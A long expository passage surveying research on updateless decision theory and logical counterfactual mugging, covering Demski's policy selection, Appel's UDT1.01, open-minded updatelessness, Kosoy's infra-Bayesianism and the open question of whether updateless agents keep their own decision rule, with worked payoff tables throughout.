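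A good stopping point also depends on when other agents stop. Demski expected games between policy-selecting agents to turn out very differently if the agents used different choices of f, since an agent that settles its policy early can leave the other to react to it. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski concluded that updateless decision theory lacks the concepts several agents need to coordinate, and suggested that this failure is connected with its trouble with logical uncertainty.

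### What the agent may learn first

One can also ask which facts the agent should learn before it chooses a policy. Appel worked out a small case in the 2018 discussion of universal inductors, where the mugging depends on the second of two bits. If the second bit is 1, the agent gets $2 provided it would have paid $1 had the bit been 0. If the second bit is 0, the predictor asks for the $1. The first, auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second bit matches it 75% of the time. The agent may look at the auxiliary bit before the mugging.

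An agent that pays regardless of the auxiliary bit earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 on average. If the agent looks at the bit first and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25, so it should refuse. Looking first and paying only when the bit is 1 therefore earns half of $1.25, or $0.625, on average.

That result depends on how the predictor treats the auxiliary bit. When the second bit is 1, the predictor has to consider what the agent would do if that bit were 0. It might keep the auxiliary bit as it is, or suppose that the auxiliary bit had been 0 too, since the two usually match. The averages for the two kinds of predictor are very different.

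| Policy | Predictor keeps the auxiliary bit as it is | Predictor supposes the auxiliary bit was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

With the second kind of predictor, an agent should choose its policy before it looks. If it sees a 1, paying can't earn it anything, because the predictor asks only about an agent that saw a 0. If it sees a 0, the mugging looks like a bad bet. An agent that chooses after looking therefore refuses in both cases and gets nothing, while one that chooses beforehand earns $0.625 on average.

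Appel's rule is that the agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed, and then choose a policy before learning anything the predictor will vary. This follows from the ordinary argument that free information never hurts. Let x be the facts the predictor holds fixed, and let V(p, x) be the value of responding to the remaining facts by policy p when x is true. Then

```
average over x of [best V(p, x)]  ≥  best p's [average over x of V(p, x)]
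```

because the agent on the left can fit its policy to x and the agent on the right has to use the same policy throughout. In the example, the left side is 0.625 and the right side is 0.5. Appel noted that the argument uses classical probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors.

An agent with a good enough early stage doesn't need to look at the auxiliary bit before fixing its policy. If it already knows how the two bits are related, it can adopt the policy "look, and pay if the auxiliary bit is 1". Learning first matters when the agent can't foresee what it will find or how important that will be, as is usual in mathematics.

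Demski's mugging over a 100-digit number shows how the rule works with a logical coin. The predictor pays if the number is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. The agent has to choose which tests to run on the number before it settles on a policy. Suppose that when the number is prime, the predictor imagines a composite number that would have passed all the tests the agent ran. The table gives the average value, as calculated before any testing, of running certain tests and then paying only if the number passes them. It assumes that one in 230 such numbers is prime.

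| Tests the agent runs first | Average value of paying if the number passes |
|---|---|
| None | −$56 |
| Is it odd? | −$6 |
| Does it have 2 or 3 as a factor? | $11 |
| Does it have any factor below 10? | $21 |
| Does it have any factor below 1,000? | About $36 |
| Does it have any factor below a million? | About $40 |
| A complete test | $0 |

Each partial test helps because the agent stops paying for numbers that had no chance of being prime. A complete test eliminates the benefit because the agent then refuses whenever the predictor asks for payment. The agent should therefore test as much as it can without finding out whether the number is prime.

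A harder case arises just before the end, when the agent can run Fermat's test. The test takes very little time, every prime this large passes it, and almost no composite number does. If the predictor keeps the test's result fixed, an agent that runs it first makes about $43, since it almost never has to pay. If the predictor imagines a typical composite number, which would fail, an agent that pays only after a pass gets nothing. Neither the mathematics of prime numbers nor a limit on thinking time determines which predictor to use. A time limit doesn't help because Fermat's test may be much quicker than a search for factors below a trillion.

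### Consulting an earlier self

Six years later, in *UDT1.01*, Appel (posting as Diffractor, 2024) planned a series of ten posts that tried to turn updateless decision theory into something a computer with limited power could run. The series begins with why an agent can't simply choose a complete policy at the start. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, a task of only ten steps contains 1,023 situations in which the agent must act, and there are about 10^308 policies. To compare them, the agent would also need to know how its surroundings respond to each one. *UDT1.01* attributes much of the subject's slow progress to writers putting all of that knowledge into the agent's prior without explaining where the agent got it.

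Appel distinguishes two kinds of observation. A *plannable* observation is one the agent can list in advance, along with a response. The predictor's request for $100 is an example. An *unplanned* observation affects what the agent does even though the agent planned no response to it. The agent's own estimate that a policy of paying is worth $4,950 is unplanned, because a different estimate would have led to a different policy, but the policy includes no response to the estimate itself. In policy selection, the prices on day f(n) are also unplanned.

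One could make more observations plannable, as Demski does by letting the policy depend on later prices. But the agent then has to calculate more to choose among these larger policies, and the results of those extra calculations are themselves unplanned, so it can't be updateless about everything it works out. Appel asked only that, however the agent uses its unplanned observations, it never do worse than if it had committed in advance to a fixed response to the plannable ones.

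The proposed agent doesn't go back to a single early stage for all purposes. Whose beliefs it uses depends on what its action affects:

- For ordinary effects on the future, it uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, such as a decision that someone made by predicting it, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that the decision affected.
- For effects on a case that didn't happen, as in Counterfactual Mugging, it uses the beliefs of the latest earlier self that didn't know which case was real.

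Appel defends the last choice by ruling out the alternatives. The agent can't consult the self that saw the digit come out differently, because there may be no fact about what that self would believe, and that self never had the power to bind this one. The agent also has no access to its future beliefs. A more recent self already knows the digit and sees no point in paying. An earlier self would prefer to wait until it was better informed. That leaves the best-informed self that could still commit without knowing the digit.

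Going back to the latest ignorant self discards much less knowledge than going back to the moment of the first commitment, which one reader of Dai's paperclip puzzle had proposed. In the prime-number mugging, an agent that checked small factors in the morning and ran a complete test at noon would use its beliefs from just before noon, when it had already ruled out the small factors. It would therefore follow one of the better rows of the table, as long as the predictor also kept those results fixed.

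The agent may set aside the earlier self's wishes and act on the ordinary effects of an action if those effects turn out to be far larger than the earlier self imagined. Appel compares this to a promise made with one life at stake, which needn't hold when the whole world is at stake. The method also corrects for cases in which the earlier self expects the later one to misjudge things, for example because an opponent can see a commitment made now but isn't clever enough to predict a decision made later.

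### Answering questions the earlier self never considered

The agent's earlier self may have formed no opinion about the digit that the predictor later asks about. The fifth part of *UDT1.01* lets the agent put questions to this earlier self, which has to think for a while before it answers. With unlimited time it will compute the digit and refuse to pay, but with no time it can't understand the question. Appel compromises by allowing time in proportion to the length of the question.

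The trillionth digit of pi takes about a dozen digits to specify, so the earlier self gets about 12 seconds. It gets about 15 for the quadrillionth. Neither is nearly enough time to compute the digit, so the agent pays. If the predictor uses the third digit, which the agent already knows is 4, the agent keeps its money. It also keeps its money if the coin is whether 206,892,346 is even, because it sees the answer as soon as it has read the number. This rule matches most people's reactions to pi and 0, and unlike f(n), it ties the agent's thinking time to the problem it faces.

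The rule makes the answer depend on how the question is worded. If the predictor specifies the billionth digit as "1 + 1 + 1…" and takes several months to finish, the agent has time to calculate the digit and can refuse to pay. Appel was happy with this, since longer questions can then be used to allow longer thinking. But the digit and the stakes are the same in both versions, so it is hard to see why a longer wording should change the answer. One reader thought the answer should depend on whether the agent trusted the predictor not to have computed the digit beforehand and to pay out if the digit had gone the other way, rather than on computing time.

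A standard logical inductor can't answer such questions one at a time. A trader deciding how to bet on one statement may look at the price of any other, so the inductor has to find every price to find one. Appel redesigned the market as a hotel with infinitely many floors, where floor n holds the statements of length n. Traders start each day at the bottom and carry their money upwards. On each floor, they may look only at prices from that floor and lower floors, on that day or earlier. Each price then depends on finitely many others, so the inductor can work out what it would have believed about a statement nobody had asked about.

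This has its own problems. A trader can't use the price of a long statement to correct the price of a shorter one, but some of Appel's arguments that the agent would approve of its own method rely on such trades. Market prices may also imply that an action has large effects on distant cases when the traders behind those prices have staked almost nothing on it. Appel thought an auction might solve this, because traders would have to stake real money on such a claim, but hadn't worked out the details.

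A trader also can't correct prices for statements of every length. If it bets on very long statements, it has to wait a very long time to get its money back, and it can't trade in the meantime. Appel was fairly confident that on day n the market can give sensible prices to statements up to any chosen multiple of n in length, and possibly to somewhat longer ones. Beyond that, the early market's prices are unavoidably "garbage", and the agent has to consult a later self that may already know how the coin landed. The trade-off that Soto described therefore returns for questions that are very long compared with the age of the market.

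Appel reported a proof that, under certain assumptions, mixing a little UDT1.01 into an agent's way of deciding improves it at least as much as mixing in any alternative. But Appel called the assumptions worryingly strong and couldn't make the method work with a logical inductor supplying its beliefs. The eighth post of Appel's series *UDT1.01* was to present an algorithm. Only the first five posts had been published by December 2025, and in November 2026 the series description still listed the eighth as forthcoming.

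## Should an agent that keeps learning go on paying?

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) imagines a version of Nesov's predictor that comes back every week instead of making its offer once. It asks for $100 each week, forever, and explains in the second week that it is still using the first week's coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay if asked. Demski assumes that the agent can afford $100 a week and values every dollar equally, then replaces the coin with the same binary digit of pi each week.

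The table compares this with a predictor that uses a fresh digit every week.

| Policy over 100 weeks | Same digit, unfavourable | Same digit, favourable | Fresh digits, half of them favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$10,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$495,000 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before anyone computes a digit, paying is worth $495,000 on average in both arrangements. One prize covers 100 payments, so with a fresh digit each week, an agent that pays is behind after ten weeks only if all ten digits went against it. The probability of that is about 1 in 1,000. With a single digit, there is an even chance that the agent pays every week and never receives a prize.

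A fully updateless agent pays forever. By its original odds, each further week of paying adds $4,950 to its expected payoff (less any discount for delay), so stopping never looks better. Computing the digit doesn't change this, because the agent still gives each parity a probability of one half. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay for the first few weeks would feel foolish by the hundredth, especially if the coin is a digit of pi.

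Not everyone shares this feeling. One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thought the case was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. Another would pay forever on a coin toss but was inclined never to pay on a digit of pi. A third asked why repetition should matter, since the agent learns nothing relevant from week to week. That is true if the agent has already heard the result of a coin toss, but an agent that can't yet compute a digit may be able to later. The third commenter also suggested that the agent might stop paying on the day it would have learned the digit if the predictor had never come.

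### A prior that prevents learning

Demski came to think that a different example, Lizard World, was more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will find itself among lizards who value updating for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy is to update everywhere, including on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where a predictor asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses, although it now knows that there are no lizards around. Even if the prior gives Lizard World only one chance in a million, refusing is the better policy when the reward is worth more than about $5 billion.

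Demski points out that when we say an updateless agent pays in Counterfactual Mugging, we assume that its prior matches the problem's description. A realistic agent starts with a broad prior and has to learn what kind of world it is in. But a broad prior contains many strange worlds, and an updateless agent keeps trying to do well in them even after it has learned that it isn't in them. No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused Omega, raised the same difficulty on a small scale.

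A commenter replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have this problem too, since one might avoid apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it after death. Demski thought the problem was worse for an updateless agent. An agent that updates can forget about the lizards once it is sure it is on Earth, but an updateless agent keeps them in its calculation whatever it sees there. Another commenter noted that worlds that punish updating might cancel out the worlds that reward it. Demski admitted overstating the case and made the weaker claim that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably often be influenced more by imaginary possibilities than by what it knows.

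Demski states two conditions an agent might meet in order to learn. Let P0 be the agent's prior, and Pn the beliefs it would have after updating on everything it has seen by time n.

- *Learning-UDT*: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to Pn.
- *Eventual Learning*: at time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P with index f(t), where f(t) grows without limit.

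No agent can meet the Learning-UDT condition in the weekly mugging on one digit. Paying every week is best according to P0, but refusing every week is best according to the beliefs of an agent that has computed the digit, so the agent's decisions can't eventually agree with both. The condition therefore works only with a prior that rules out such problems.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent acts on a lagging set of beliefs, much as it does under policy selection, and it eventually stops paying. In week t it uses the beliefs it had in week f(t). Suppose it computes the digit in week 20. If f(t) is the square root of t, it acts on that knowledge from week 400, after paying $39,900. If f(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, it keeps paying for about 20,000 years, for a total of about $105 million. With a new digit every week, either agent keeps paying as long as its lagging beliefs don't include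 that week's digit, which is the behaviour Demski wants. But the definition sets no minimum lag, so it also allows an agent with f(t) = t, which updates on everything.

Demski does not insist on Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality, and gives the main objection to an imagined critic: an agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. In week 1, for example, the square-root agent values each payment from week 400 onwards at $4,950, so it would like to bind itself to continue paying. Keeping the agent updateless and giving it a prior that excludes endless muggings requires a reason to think that they can't happen. Demski concedes that they can, but replies that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would keep its own rule. An agent with a broad and foolish prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance. The critic also says that an updateless agent gives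 up money only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is good only if the prior is good.

### What an open-minded agent may revise

Demski was defending an idea from Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, who were concerned with agents that haven't thought of everything. An agent can be uncertain which of several possibilities is true, or it can fail to conceive of one of them at all. Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent *closed-minded* if it sticks to its plan when it discovers a possibility it had missed. An *open-minded* agent does the following instead:

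1. It adds the new possibility to its list.
2. It works out the prior it should have had at the start, given everything now on the list.
3. It follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

The agent may therefore change which possibilities it considers and how much weight it gives each, but it must not give a possibility more weight merely because it has learned that the possibility is real. A commenter who had worked on the proposal added that the original idea also let the agent revise its prior after reflecting on how one should set priors.

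An open-minded agent of this kind pays in the ordinary mugging, because it has always known that the coin could land either way. By the same reasoning, it should pay forever in the weekly mugging on one coin, because another visit reveals no new possibility. If the agent had never thought about the digit until the predictor mentioned it, it would ask what odds it should have given each parity. If it decided on equal odds, it would again pay every week. Macé and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether computing the digit gives the agent grounds to revise those odds, along with the rest of logical uncertainty.

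Their own example is a game of Chicken, in which two players drive at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Alice's opponent is a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if neither does. At first she thinks every predictor is sensible and will swerve if it foresees that she never will, so she plans never to swerve. Then she sees the predictor drive straight on, and realises that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve. Suppose she should have given crazy predictors a 20% chance from the start. Then her old plan was worth −2 on average, while swerving when the predictor doesn't is worth −1, so the open-minded Alice swerves. But a sensible predictor can foresee this, and will drive straight at her to make her think of crazy predictors. Against that predictor she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded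 Alice would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always choose the policy that is best under the revised prior and also protect the agent from this kind of exploitation. They prefer choosing the best policy to protecting the agent. An alternative version keeps the old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but here that means accepting −2 instead of −1.

An open-minded agent might not want to stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness takes more computing, may lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or makes other agents respond less well to it, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. They therefore do not establish that open-minded agents are reflectively consistent. The last reason matters most in a mugging, where the prize depends on a simulation.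 In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, someone objected that an agent can't expect its future beliefs to differ from its present ones in any particular direction. The reply was that open-minded agents needn't break this principle, which in any case doesn't tell Alice what to do once she has thought of crazy predictors.

Working out the prior one should have had is also difficult. One popular rule keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities fixed, but it fails when discovering the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. An agent that adds hypotheses along the way may also lose its guarantee of learning. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2022), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, showed that under one scheme for adding them, the agent's beliefs need not converge on the true hypothesis, whereas a standard Bayesian's would.

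### Learning which prior is right

Demski extends open-mindedness to the prior as a whole. Suppose designers want to build an updateless AI that uses the human prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. The AI will be able to find out which is correct, and acting on a mixture of the two would be disastrous by the standards of the correct one. The designers would therefore want the AI to update on which candidate is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

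Slepnev objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already learn in such cases. If a long calculation shows which of two envelopes contains $100 and which leads to a loss of $10,000, the best policy is to do the calculation and open the one with $100. Demski replied with the example of an AI that doesn't know whether rainbows or puppies are valuable. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The AI gives the two theories even odds and will find out which is true. The table shows the average value of its four policies, first if each theory's values apply only to the world in which that theory is true, and then if they apply equally to both worlds.

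| Policy | Each theory cares about its own world | Each theory cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, the AI acts on what it learns, as Slepnev said it would. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies are valuable. Demski calls theories of the second kind "nosy neighbors". Slepnev wasn't sure they made sense. Demski granted that they might not, but argued that a broad prior contains plenty of nonsense, which is hard to exclude without learning.

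This is a good argument against freezing a prior that the agent doesn't trust. It is less clearly an argument against paying every week for a digit of pi, because the agent may trust its original even odds in that case.

### Paying for some of the weeks

Demski also looked for a principle that would make an agent pay sometimes. One idea, which Garrabrant and Appel had both suggested, is that the agent's possible selves bargain with one another, and the weight each one gets depends on the bargain. Suppose the predictor will visit five times and the agent has $500. Demski uses a simple bargaining rule in which the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases.

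| Times the agent agrees to pay | Wealth in the reward case | Wealth in the asking case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy, and it has an obvious gap, because the self that pays gets nothing from the bargain and so has no reason to take part. Demski has to assume that the mugging is part of some larger deal.

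The result also has little to do with learning. Maximising the product gives the same answer as maximising the average logarithm of wealth at even odds, so a fully updateless agent that values each extra dollar less as it gets richer would also pay exactly twice. An agent with $100,000 would pay all five times, and if the visits continued it would stop only after about 495 payments. The agent stops because of the total cost, so it should also refuse a single request for a large enough sum. For this reason, one of Demski's commenters had asked why the problem needed repetition when higher stakes would do.

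### Committing early or learning more

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued that no theory can give an agent all the benefits of both learning and commitment. An agent that computes a digit of pi and acts on the result can do better wherever the digit is useful, but it can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. Soto's wider concern is bargaining. In Chicken, a player who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but waiting encourages the other to drive straight. Each player may therefore try to commit to driving straight first, before thinking about the other and perhaps finding a reason to give way, and if both do this they crash.

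Learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use doesn't help, because the choice would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. Soto made the same point about stopping points. The agent has no difficulty when it can foresee how a fact will be useful. For example, it could resolve to compute the trillionth digit of pi if a quiz host asks for it, and to ignore the digit if a mugger does. But it usually can't foresee every situation in which a fact will matter.

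Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent has always been free to learn anything, as long as it then responds as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and restated the problem as a choice about which future information the agent's actions should depend on. The agent must make this choice using its prior, and agents with different priors will choose differently. Yudkowsky is right about the one-off mugging, where an agent can safely compute the digit and pay anyway. But that works because the earlier self foresaw the mugging well enough to choose a response, and Soto's point concerns situations that the earlier self did not foresee that well.

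Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It pays when the predictor uses a real coin but refuses once it has computed a logical one. It therefore forgoes the profit on fresh digits, though it could still build a successor that pays if it foresaw the muggings. The commenter accepted that loss. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply distinguished, and worried that other agents might gain an advantage by ignoring the distinction. The commenter asked for a realistic bargaining problem in which being updateless about mathematics helps, and Soto did not supply one in that exchange. A participant in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* also questioned the distinction, asking whether recognising a mathematical fact is just another experience,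 in which case whatever one says about coins would also apply to digits.

Soto thought open-mindedness faces the same trade-off, because it too relies on the agent's current beliefs about which commitments are wise. A defender replied that if the agent has a specific and weighty reason to think open-mindedness will hurt it, then it should stop being open-minded according to the open-minded rule itself. Without such a reason, assuming harm would be arbitrary. This reply defends the rule as a standard for judging decisions, but it doesn't protect an agent from dangers it hasn't thought of.

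In a comment on Demski's post, Soto put the dilemma more starkly: an agent either updates and risks learning something harmful, or doesn't and stays "entrenched forever". Demski answered that the agent could accept the weekly offer finitely many times, or in some fraction of the weeks, and so get part of both benefits. Soto replied that the agent must still either accept or refuse each time. Both are right about the weekly mugging. An agent that pays for 100 weeks and then stops has an average gain of $495,000 by its original odds and can lose at most $10,000, but no general principle gives 100 as the number of weeks. Soto again preferred to study agents' actual priors, while Demski still expected general theory to help if its assumptions became more realistic.

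### Learning mathematics but keeping a prior over physics

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, takes a more definite position. She and Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents whose environment is too complicated to model in full. As she explained on the podcast AXRP, a hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions. For a sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0 and the others could be anything. The agent has a prior over hypotheses, and judges a policy under each hypothesis by its worst average result under any distribution in the set.

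The agent can't fully model a predictor, since the predictor is modelling the agent. Kosoy lets the predictor forecast anything, but treats a false forecast as leading to infinite reward. The agent plans for the worst case, and an infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent plans as though the forecast will be correct. She and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with a formal way of saying that an event is impossible.

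To stay consistent after the coin lands, the agent keeps two extra numbers: the prior probability of the case it is in and the expected value of the case that didn't happen. With Nesov's payoffs, an agent that has just heard the request would calculate as follows.

| Forecast | Agent pays | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It will pay | 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950 | Infinite (false forecast) |
| It will refuse | Infinite (false forecast) | 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 0 |
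| Worst case | 4,950 | 0 |

The agent therefore pays. Kosoy imagines it learning this model by playing the game repeatedly with new tosses. The method works only if outcomes don't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero, because the agent could never test a forecast about such a situation. A real coin meets this condition, but a digit of pi that the agent's hypothesis already fixes seems not to, since one of the two cases then has probability zero.

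Mathematical facts require a further theory. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, builds one from hypotheses that cover both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. Kosoy later sketched what it would mean for this kind of agent to learn. The agent first runs computational experiments, then writes a program to deal with the outside world. To count as learning, its losses must approach those of the best policy under the true mathematical hypothesis, given enough computing power. She wrote that such an agent will not endorse a logical mugging that reuses the same coin indefinitely, but will endorse one that uses a new coin every time or changes coins every so many rounds.

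Her reason is that a learning agent must eventually act on what it has learned, and it can't do that while paying forever for the sake of a case it has ruled out. In the example of weekly payments, an agent that keeps paying on an unfavourable digit does $100 a week worse than the best policy for that digit, and its average shortfall never shrinks. If it stops after 1,000 weeks, its total shortfall is $100,000, which averages ten cents a week over a million weeks.

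The same argument doesn't carry over to physics. A physical experiment can trap the agent permanently, so it can't safely try everything and has to rely on its prior. But it can repeat a calculation as often as it likes, as long as running calculations has no significant side effects. In a December 2025 comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Kosoy therefore recommended keeping to one's prior about physics while learning about logic. She expected her condition to imply something like Eventual Learning but had not yet proved it, and she had left open exactly when a coin counts as new.

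Kosoy's position matches the intuition that an agent should stop paying when the same digit is used again and keep paying when the digit is new. It is less useful for Nesov's original problem, because a guarantee about long-run losses doesn't determine what an agent does the first time someone asks for $100.

### Would an updateless agent keep its own rule?

When Demski wrote in 2024, it was only a conjecture that updateless agents are reflectively consistent. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched proofs under strong assumptions. In their simplest result, they assume that the agent chooses its whole policy at once and that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy then produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The two do equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They found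 this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one huge calculation, which leaves no later decisions for it to trust.

A more realistic agent works out each action when it needs it. To show that this agent also leaves itself alone, they assume that each act of rewriting changes only one future response, and that the agent expects its separately chosen actions to fit together. They also make several assumptions about what it can compute:

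- It is certain that its later decisions will follow its own decision rule.
- It can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and expected values.
- Its estimate of how well its best future action will turn out is at least as high as if it had already found that action.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They know of a framework that handles the self-reference without contradiction, but it takes too much computation to be feasible. So the proofs do not yet apply to the computationally limited agents for which a digit of pi can serve as a coin.

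Another assumption is that rewriting a future response is worth exactly as much as knowing that one will give that response anyway. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post described how this could fail. A person who programs an AI to take a certain action decides much as other humans do, but the AI that takes the action a thousand years later may decide much as other advanced AIs do. If what others do depends on which kind of decision it is, the programmer may not want to leave the choice to the AI. Demski accepted that a proof would have to assume that such cases don't occur, which the commenter thought was a big assumption to make about the real world.

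For limited agents, Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they want an agent that sets its prior aside when better information arrives, unless it has a reason not to. Their example is a mugging on a coin of unknown bias. The agent considers every bias equally likely and sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor keeps those tosses fixed, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, in line with Appel's rule about what to learn first. At Nesov's stakes, it should refuse only if it puts the probability of the asking case above 100/101, which would take 100 practice tosses that all came up on the asking side. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

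This is hard to carry over to calculation, because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer. The observation could be the agent's complete set of beliefs, but a statement listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any statement to which it currently assigns a probability, so the agent can't weigh up what it might come to believe. Eisenstat has proposed extra consistency rules for very long statements that would avoid this problem. The agent would also need sensible beliefs about what follows from each of its possible responses, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture which further rules would provide them.

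Even if this programme succeeds, the agent may keep paying on a repeated digit. It would act on new information only where its choice barely affects the value of other cases. In the weekly mugging, each payment is still worth $10,000 to the version of the agent in the reward case, however long ago the agent computed the digit.
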